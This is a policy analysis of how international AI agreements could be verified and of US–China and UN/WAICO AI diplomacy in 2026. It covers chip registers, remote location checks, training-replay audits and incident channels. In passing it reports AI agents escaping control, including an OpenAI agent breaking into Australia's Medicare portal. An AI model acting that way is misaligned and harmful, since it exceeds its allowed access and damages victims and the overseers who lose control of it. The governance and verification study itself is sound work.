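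Counting chips is more promising than searching for secret buildings, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also argues. Fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips in 2023, so manufacturers could register each chip before it left the factory. In an essay for the Hudson Institute, Feith cites estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from China's Huawei. A register of American chips would therefore cover most new computing power and could be updated with every sale. But it would reveal who was buying chips, including armed forces, and would miss chips already sold unless their owners declared them.

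A chip's location can be checked remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes $t$ seconds puts the chip within a distance

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate of under $1 million for several dozen servers over several years. The check takes seconds and reveals only a rough position.

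Knowing where a chip is doesn't show who is using it or for what, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats these as separate questions. Washington's November 2026 measure against Chinese firms concerned American chips in data centres abroad, and a location check would have shown that those chips were where they were supposed to be.

### What a chip has run

A conditional slowdown depends on knowing what developers are training, and the technology for checking this is the least ready. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the work uses. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. Even at that accuracy, most alarms would be false if few jobs were AI training. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs were AI training,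 and the software were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others. The 95 percent figure also comes from settings where the cloud company was cooperating.

Replaying part of the training would be stronger evidence. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. A checker picks some stretches at random, runs them again and sees whether each leads to the next saved copy. If 5 percent of the stretches were false and each replay gave a clear answer, 60 samples would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one:

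$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

Researchers have not yet developed secure and efficient versions for frontier training. Replaying a run also requires the model's weights and training data, which a laboratory would least like a rival to see. Harack and colleagues propose a way round this:

1. While the model is training, the hardware produces a short code from the data involved. This is called a cryptographic commitment. It identifies the data without revealing them.
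2. The developer later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, run the agreed checks and release only the results.

The codes could come from security features in the newest chips or from separate devices attached to the network. An advantage of separate devices is that both sides could inspect them, and Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install them in as little as several months. New meters inside the chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips had them.

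*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could be fitted to existing chips without confidential data leaving the site. A version posted for comment says the design needs more scrutiny on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. Baker and colleagues likewise expect hardware checks to be unreliable until research advances. In the meantime, states could use whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. These methods need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

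The Oxford study concludes that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The estimate allows for some unfavourable conditions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and training spread over many sites, but it assumes that governments want the system. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and says that China has essentially no community working on verification for treaties. If that is still true, the effort that the five-year estimate depends on has hardly begun. The Oxford study also shares several authors with the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, so the two papers' favourable views of verification are not fully independent.

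### Test results and incidents

Checking a test result is closer to being practical. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a recent demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Each could see the result without seeing the others' data. A developer could use this method to let a foreign institute test a model without handing over the model's weights. The institute could also keep its test questions secret, which matters if they contain knowledge about biological weapons. Once the two sides had agreed on the code, results might take hours or days.

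Harack thinks this approach could work at scale now for commercial models. He doubts it would protect state secrets, because companies designed the underlying chip features to serve business customers, not to resist the intelligence services of the United States or China. A more basic limit is that a verified score shows the rival how one model did on one test, and the laboratory might have a more capable, undeclared model.

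According to the Oxford study, states can't yet verify an arrangement for detecting and responding to AI emergencies through monitoring of computing, and whether they could in five years is only a "maybe". Incident notification is much easier to check, since the receiving state can compare the notice with its own logs, probably within hours.

Companies are likely to cause more of the delay. OpenAI, for example, took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Bucknall and colleagues note that public databases rely on news reports, so if an accident stays inside a laboratory, whistleblowers may be a rival's only source.

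### How late is too late

The table applies these findings to condition 3, that the parties can notice breaches in time. The delays are rough estimates because nobody has measured them between rival states.

| Commitment | Likely delay with present methods | When detection would be too late |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Days to months if the accident crosses a border; perhaps never if it doesn't | Once the injured state retaliates, possibly within days |
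| Exchange of test methods | Days, since each side can try the method on its own models | Rarely, because a poor method costs the recipient little |
| Weight security | Up to a year, if auditors certify laboratories annually | Once someone has stolen the weights |
| Conditional slowdown | Months, or until the developer releases the model | Before the cheater has gained a decisive lead |
| Halt above a computing ceiling | Weeks with frequent inspections; longer for an undeclared site | As little as a day for a large enough cluster |

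Rivals could therefore start notifying each other and exchanging tests without new verification technology. Both sides would benefit even if they sometimes failed to notice a breach.

A slowdown, by contrast, would give inspectors some time to detect violations, because Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. If inspectors came once a month and had a 50 percent chance of detecting a forbidden run on each visit, a three-month run would escape notice 12.5 percent of the time. At 20 percent per visit, it would escape 51 percent of the time. No study gives the actual chance of detection per visit, and the lag formula allows very little undetected cheating when a decisive lead is at stake.

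Rivals could start without good verification by keeping the first slowdown short. If both sides agreed to pause for one month and the follower cheated throughout, making normal progress, a leader that started seven months ahead would still be about six months ahead. The follower would have less to gain from cheating than in a longer pause, and both sides could test their methods of checking. But a month would allow little time for safety research, and longer pauses would need checks that do not yet exist.

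### Models that anyone can download

Even perfect monitoring of large data centres would miss much of what people do with open-weight models, because some of these models run on consumer hardware. RAND's methods do not necessarily cover such small-scale use.

The delay gained by limiting closed models depends on how far open models trail them. Ansari cites an assessment that Chinese models have become competitive within months of leading American releases, and several of the best-known open models are Chinese. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a seven-month American lead, which is a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models, though that gap may be larger or smaller and will vary by task. If the gap were seven months, open developers outside the agreement would reach the limit about seven months after the closed laboratories had stopped there.

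Capability also spreads as AI becomes cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Stanford's finding that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, halving about every three months. Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computing power each year. If the requirement halved annually, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take $10^{25}$ in a little over three years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering any ceiling on computing power, and each reduction would bring smaller clusters under inspection.

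For now, though, training remains concentrated. The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Gomes cites. If both governments restricted the release of dangerous models, the restrictions would cover most of the developers able to train a new frontier model.

Gomes argues that restrictions on open models could make the world less safe. Only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the chips used for AI, so for many others a downloaded model is one of the few ways to build AI services they control. If those countries lost access to open models, they might turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers that their regulators can't supervise. He cites a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using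 prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American authorities broke it up. He adds that closed models can also lose their safeguards if the provider lets customers retrain them.

Gomes's evidence shows that people work around bans on tools and hardware, but it doesn't show that this makes catastrophic misuse more likely than open release would. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, which nobody can do with a copy on someone else's computer. Gomes accepts that open weights let people remove safeguards, and cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that current protections against this are inadequate. He prefers to put controls into the chips, but Ansari thinks the main designs still need research, and they would arrive too late for most chips now in use.

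The argument is stronger against a general ban than against a rule for the few most capable models. Two governments could leave existing and smaller models open and require developers to pass agreed tests before publishing the weights of a new frontier model. Gomes himself considers testing before release a useful safeguard. China would probably give up more, because its companies have won many users abroad with open models.

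Each side could easily check whether the other had published a model, because it could download the weights the same day and run its own tests. But if the model proved dangerous, no one could recall the copies already downloaded. Each side would therefore have to test the other's models before release, either inside the rival's laboratory or with the privacy-protecting methods that Harack considers unproven against a major intelligence service.

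## What the United States and China have agreed so far

Rivals can warn each other of AI accidents and compare their tests without new verification technology. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed a channel for such warnings when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Three years later, the American and Chinese governments have agreed to set one up, but neither has said publicly what would count as an incident or who would answer a message.

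### Geneva and Peru, 2024

According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious at Woodside about a "red phone" for AI emergencies, and the two sides authorised talks. A large American delegation went to Geneva for the talks in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

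The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and sent specialists in AI safety and critical technologies. Beijing seemed to see the dialogue more as it had seen earlier climate talks, as an important part of a wider effort to stabilise relations. That aim made export controls an obvious subject for its officials to raise.

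People who dealt with Beijing at the time disagree about how seriously it took the danger. Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders cared mainly about spreading AI through their economy, so losing control of a frontier model seemed abstract to them. That would mean they thought disaster unlikely. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts Sullivan's account. He says China fell behind because its laboratories lacked computing power, and that its technologists follow American work closely. If he is right, Beijing may have understood the risk and still seen little reason to discuss limits with a rival that was restricting its access to chips.

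In November 2024, after Donald Trump had won the US election, Biden and Xi reached an understanding in Peru about nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Perry World House describes a narrower promise that only a human may launch a strike. Under the narrower version, an AI system could still interpret radar data and recommend a launch, as long as a person made the decision. Neither version covers conventional forces.

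Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. The two governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years after Geneva, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

### Talks resume after Mythos

In spring 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon because it could break into other computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May, a senior American official said that the White House wanted a channel for discussing AI but had not decided how formal it should be.

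Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. A month earlier, the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs. Remler warned the administration to keep its expectations realistic. The newspaper noted a worry from earlier negotiations on trade and cybersecurity, in which Beijing had argued that it was behind and obtained terms that Washington later regretted.

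Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed in May to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted solely to AI. The talks took place just before Xi's state visit in September and were part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Chinese state radio station 总台环球资讯广播 in *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). The US Treasury had thus taken over a subject that security officials had led in 2024.

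Suspicion remained. Before the visit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were arguing that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected the US to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, and the US Commerce Department tightened them two months later.

### Two lists in September

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate lists of results instead of a joint statement, and HK01's *中美成果清單比較* compares them. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), has eight points, the seventh of which is on AI.

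| Matter | White House list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue | A Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
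| Military crises | Nothing | The two militaries will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention |
| Nuclear arms | Trump promoted arms control talks with China and Russia | Nothing |

The lists match on the two commitments that matter most here, the dialogue and the incident channel, and conflict only over the name. When a reporter asked about this, China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording and that all parties could keep discussing the matter and seek consensus, according to 赵 (2026), in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*. The ministry politely declined to confirm that Xi had agreed to anything. The name could cause trouble later because most researchers use "superintelligence", the American term, for systems far more capable than people. Under that definition, the American text would cover almost none of the accidents that the channel is for.

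China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in 中国网's *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026) that the two presidents also agreed to work together against the misuse of AI, which is in neither list. He added that the countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which was probably a complaint about export controls.

Neither government published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or the name of the office that would report it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The lists also contain no promise to protect model weights and no limit on development.

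### What was settled in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the two presidents met again, Bessent said in a speech in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the exchange of test methods that analysts have proposed. He also described the incident channel as a direct line for serious cases, which is slightly more specific than either September list.

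Six days later, the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to advanced chips irritated Beijing, as did a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groups in AI, as Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reported.

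Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. In the Chinese account, which Global Times took from Xinhua, Xi asked for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, so that AI would always remain under human control. The account does not mention military decisions or guardrails.

Bessent told the American business channel CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The evidence so far is a cabinet member's television interview, and Beijing has not publicly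 confirmed the agreement.

Bessent's two phrases also describe different promises. The first would cover even automatic air defences, but the second is narrower and might not. Later in the same interview he spoke of launching a "major military operation", so he probably meant the narrower promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as major and how much a person must do to be involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. Requiring a person to be involved may not prevent this, because an officer who approves fifty recommendations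 an hour is involved in each one.

The reported "minimum guardrails" come from Trump. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented them as an agreement, but quoted him telling NBC that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of the word minimum. On 20 November he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. He may have been referring to the promise on military decisions that Bessent described, or to future talks.

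By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the AI dialogue's November round had taken place. Officials may have met without publicity, or counted the summit itself as the round. The two countries' new Board of Trade, by contrast, met for the first time on 13 November, by video, and China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, gave one likely reason for the difference. He said that farm trade is fairly easy to advance compared with AI and chip controls, and that both sides may want to begin with something that produces results. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with decisions pending on tariff cuts and the trade truce.

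### What the channel still lacks

The first thing missing is a threshold for what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo has suggested unauthorised access by an agent, and Kyle Chan has suggested serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also speaking to VOA, divided possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A single definition would have to cover both, though they probably call for different messages. After an accident, the country where the agent was built has to admit something. After an attack by criminals, the injured country is likely to speak first, both to request help and to ask whether the other government was involved.

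Neither government has named the officials who would send and receive these messages. Triolo expects the job to need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Bessent's Treasury can negotiate an agreement, but it is unlikely to have staff who can compare server logs in the middle of the night. Trump has also just replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages. At least four Chinese agencies supported the 2024 talks: the science ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Unless Beijing puts one office in charge, an American duty officer won't know which agency to call, and officials at all of them may feel they lack the authority to reply.

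Even a well-staffed office can only report incidents it knows about, so Triolo's point that both countries first need rules requiring companies to report to their own governments applies to the channel too. With a delay like the one after the Medicare breach, a warning would reach Beijing too late to prevent a misunderstanding. The threshold for reporting to the domestic government should also be lower than the threshold for reporting abroad, so that officials rather than company lawyers judge which incidents are serious enough to share with the other country.

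The last gap is the protection of sensitive information. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its durability will depend on this protection. A notice explaining how an agent escaped could help others build one that escapes too, and a reply listing the affected machines shows where a country's defences are weak. Washington already accuses Chinese actors of copying its models, and Bessent has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, so American officials would hesitate to send much detail. The two sides could agree on a short standard form and a rule that neither publishes the other's notices. Similar secrecy made it easier for American and Soviet naval officers to admit mistakes to each other.

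These gaps would take time to fill even if both countries acted in good faith. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested starting more modestly, with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Experts told VOA that the November round would be a success if the two sides merely exchanged some information about recent incidents and safety practices. There is no public sign yet that they have.

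### Shared alarm or symbolism

One reading of this record is that fear led both governments to cooperate after general appeals had failed. In 2024 Chinese officials in Geneva treated loss of control as an academic question, and in 2025 the Trump administration showed little interest in it. After Mythos, both governments agreed to talk and then to set up a channel. Chinese experts close to policy now make the American argument. A text from CISS, the Tsinghua University centre where Xiao is deputy director, warns that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation, and that neither country benefits if small groups can use AI to make biological weapons.

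The sequence of events supports this reading, but Biden and Xi made their nuclear promise well before Mythos, so leaders can agree on something easy without a shock. The claim that alarm in both capitals had reopened the talks also came from American officials, and Beijing had another motive. In 2026 it was repairing its wider relationship with Washington through a trade truce, tariff cuts and three summits. A government that feared the accidents themselves would most want the channel when relations worsen. But if Beijing still sees AI talks as a key part of the wider relationship, it may drop them at that point, as it has dropped military contacts in earlier crises.

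The other reading is that the commitments are symbolic. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology and, according to Interfax-Ukraine, added that Americans would not allow it to happen. A day later he announced joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are compatible if he objects only to rules made by international bodies and is willing to make a deal with one other leader, which would suit an approach based on narrow commitments. But he also opposed "anything to control" AI, and any guardrail would probably control it to some degree.

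Beijing, by contrast, wants the talks to cover "globally applicable rules and standards", as Wang Yi told American visitors in October (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). If Chinese negotiators treat the incident channel as a first step towards such rules, they will be asking Trump to accept something he has promised to prevent.

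The public evidence does not fully support the claim, also made by people who doubt the agreements, that China rejects a slowdown. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's list of results and Wang's account contain neither a proposal to slow down nor a refusal. Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University, told 总台环球资讯广播 that both countries have a responsibility to manage the pace of AI development as well as its direction. He does not speak for the government, and a country that is trying to catch up has reasons to favor managing its rival's pace. It seems safe to say only that neither government has publicly asked the other to slow down.

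Chip controls are the sceptics' best evidence that the United States puts competition with China ahead of cooperation. Washington tightened them three days before a summit at which it hoped to discuss shared risks. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and Trump said that he would sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling none. Yet the controls did less visible damage to the talks than in 2024. Beijing protested, but the meeting went ahead and Xi still asked for coordination on AI safety. He seems to have become more willing to treat chip controls and AI safety as separate subjects. Outsiders cannot tell whether the United States would have obtained more without the new rules, such as a written text on military AI or a formal round of the dialogue.

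The sceptics are right that nothing published so far requires an official in either country to do anything differently. Their conclusion that neither side is serious is less convincing, because governments that wanted only a gesture could have stopped at the dialogue. An incident channel is easier to hold them to, because when an AI agent next escapes, it will be clear whether anyone uses the channel.

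### The first two conditions

Condition 1 was that the rivals fear some outcome more than they value the gain from ignoring it. There is modest evidence that this holds for accidents and third-party attacks. But a channel that imposes no duties requires almost no sacrifice, so even a slight fear would be enough for a government to accept one. Neither side has yet given up anything it values, such as a chip sale, a secret or part of a technological lead. The promise on military decisions could require a large sacrifice if it restricted automated weapons, but nobody has defined it tightly enough to do that. The agreements therefore provide very little evidence about whether either government would accept a limit on development.

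Condition 2, that negotiators can write a commitment precisely, has not yet been met in public. The most precise promise is the nuclear one from 2024. A launch is a single event that everyone can recognise, and both leaders already wanted humans to control the decision. "Incident", "major military action" and "guardrail" have no agreed meaning, and the two governments do not use the same name for the technology.

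The United States and China have had little time to do better. By late November their September agreement was about nine weeks old, and even the Moscow hotline, which had a detailed technical plan, took about ten weeks to open after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement to build it. If the United States and China still haven't defined an incident by the spring, the delay will be harder to justify, because governments drafted the whole 1986 convention on nuclear accidents in four months.

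Nobody outside the two governments knows of a warning that has passed through the AI channel. All three summits of 2026 were friendly, so nothing has tested whether Beijing would reply during a confrontation over Taiwan, or whether Washington would admit to an accident that embarrassed a leading US company.

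## The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. Most governments are similarly exposed to AI agents built elsewhere but have no part in the US–China talks. Some could also weaken a US–China deal by hosting the training runs or publishing the models that it restricts. The United Nations (UN) already includes nearly all of these governments, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is open to any state. Neither can force the United States or China to do anything, but they might make a narrow deal between the two easier to write and to extend.

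### The UN's panel and its dialogue

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed an advisory body of experts, who served in a personal capacity. For its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none. The experts recommended a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments. They also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but did not recommend one at that stage.

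The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue brings governments, companies and researchers together once a year to discuss AI policy. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI.

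In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach, but two American scientists serve on it, as do two Chinese scientists. The panel had about five months to write its first report, which was due in time for the Geneva session.

Neither body can inspect laboratories, demand company records or set binding rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

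The UN panel's lack of access to companies probably matters more than its lack of legal force. Climate scientists can measure temperatures without an oil company's cooperation, but most of the evidence about escaped AI agents is on the developer's servers. METR and Redwood Research could examine a week of OpenAI's July records only because OpenAI invited them. The panel can summarise an analysis like theirs, but it can't make an unwilling company allow one. An annual report will also be partly out of date by the time governments discuss it.

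The panel also competes with the International AI Safety Report, which experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio have published since January 2025, with advisers from about 30 countries, including China. The UN panel's main advantage is that the whole General Assembly had a say in choosing its members. A government that belonged to none of the seven earlier initiatives will find it harder to dismiss the panel's findings as the opinion of a few rich countries.

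### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every member state. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council can do very little about frontier AI unless the United States and China already agree. In a Council debate on AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI.

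When the five do agree, the Council can quickly extend a rule to the whole world. In early 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to running a network that sold nuclear equipment abroad. That April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to make it illegal to help terrorists and other private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It bound even states that had never joined the treaties on those weapons. The United States and China could use the same route for a narrow AI rule, such as a duty to keep criminals from stealing the weights of the most capable models. Other countries might resent it, since some complained in 2004 that fifteen governments were making law for everyone else. Poor countries might also lack the staff to carry it out, as some have with Resolution 1540.

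Voluntary texts attract support more easily than binding ones. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Neither resolution required its sponsors to change anything at home.

Twenty countries, about a tenth of the UN's membership, and the European Union have also issued a joint statement on human control of AI. The statement's main limitation is that governments can support the principle, as Trump and Xi reportedly did for military decisions, without agreeing on what human control requires a person to do or who would check.

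### What WAICO's members signed

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) dates the proposal to 26 July 2025 and presents it as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

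Almost a year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Guterres attended (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four aims:

- to develop and apply AI for people's benefit and make it available to all;
- to expand international cooperation and create a fair, non-discriminatory environment for AI development;
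- to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI technologies and services;
- to address AI's risks together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation is to match members that need AI products or skills with members that can supply them, and to help members train people and build capacity. Its other functions are to coordinate members' development strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage joint work on open-source AI, support the UN's work on AI governance, and cooperate with other international organisations.

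Only the fourth aim concerns safety, and it is very general. In Magliveras's account, the agreement contains no duty to report an incident, test a model before release, protect its weights or stop at an agreed limit. The function on rules and standards is broad enough to cover such commitments later if members want them. The function on open-source AI may conflict with limits on publishing dangerous open-weight models. The agreement is limited to civilian AI, but that still leaves room to address incidents like the two in 2026, since the agents behind both belonged to a private company.

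### Votes, money and ratification

WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson, taking fair regional representation into account. It needs two thirds of the members for a quorum and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can adopt a decision by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting.

In principle, this allows a minority of the membership to decide. With the 29 original signatories as members, a quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would pass a decision if everyone present voted. (Magliveras gives 13, but two thirds of 20 is slightly more than 13.) With 38 members, 18 votes could be enough. China has no veto under these rules, so the other members could formally outvote it.

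China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the organisation and paying for it. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into ten classes and has a further one for the least developed. WAICO can also earn revenue from cooperative projects, and its Council may accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations, provided that it does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore pay for a training programme in Africa if the Council approved. Many international organisations take private money, but a donor to WAICO might be selling the technology that WAICO is helping to set standards for.

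The WAICO agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that the organization could begin with three members and a quorum of two, and then stay small. A member can leave with at least a year's notice.

China ratified first. The Standing Committee of its National People's Congress approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to the published decision. The Russian state news service Vesti reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed Russia's acceptance. Klerk.ru, a Russian site for accountants, gives 26 November as the effective date of both Russia's decree and the agreement itself. The agreement would need a third ratification to enter into force then, and Klerk.ru does not identify one, so it may have confused the two dates.

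WAICO began to meet without waiting for legal certainty. Members held what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls its first summit in Beijing that month. Iran's delegates proposed the ethics department and said some other members liked the idea. They also asked for affordable access to models and computing power, and complained about technological restrictions and the military use of AI, which is outside WAICO's remit.

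### Who joined and who stayed out

According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), ten of the original signatories were African and twelve were Asian. The others included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The financial news outlet Yicai reported that China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November.

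No G7 or EU country was among the original signatories, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. More surprisingly, SESEC's list of the first 37 members omits India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, which all belong to the BRICS group with China. Singapore and Saudi Arabia are also missing. Several of these countries have money, engineers or large data centres, and they may prefer to keep good relations with American suppliers.

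SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's 37 members account for nearly half of the world's land and population. China accounts for a large share of that population, and SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities. A safety rule that applied only within WAICO would cover the Chinese laboratories but none of the leading American ones.

Members have given self-interested reasons for joining. Russia's deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said membership would help promote Russian AI products in foreign markets, according to Interfax. Kazakhstan's government wanted to learn from other countries' experience and narrow its technological gap, according to a draft decision reported by Mail.ru. Such reasons may keep members in the organisation, but they give members little incentive to restrain AI development, and a country that joins to get more computing power will not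 be eager to discuss limiting it.

### A seat, a sphere of influence or a place for safety work

WAICO's supporters say that it gives a seat to countries that Western forums leave out. Guterres described it as a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023 and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Xi called the organisation "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and a response to the Global South. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports both speeches. China's *Economic Daily* similarly argues that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries have far too small a part in it. The UN advisory body's count of 118 excluded countries supports this complaint.

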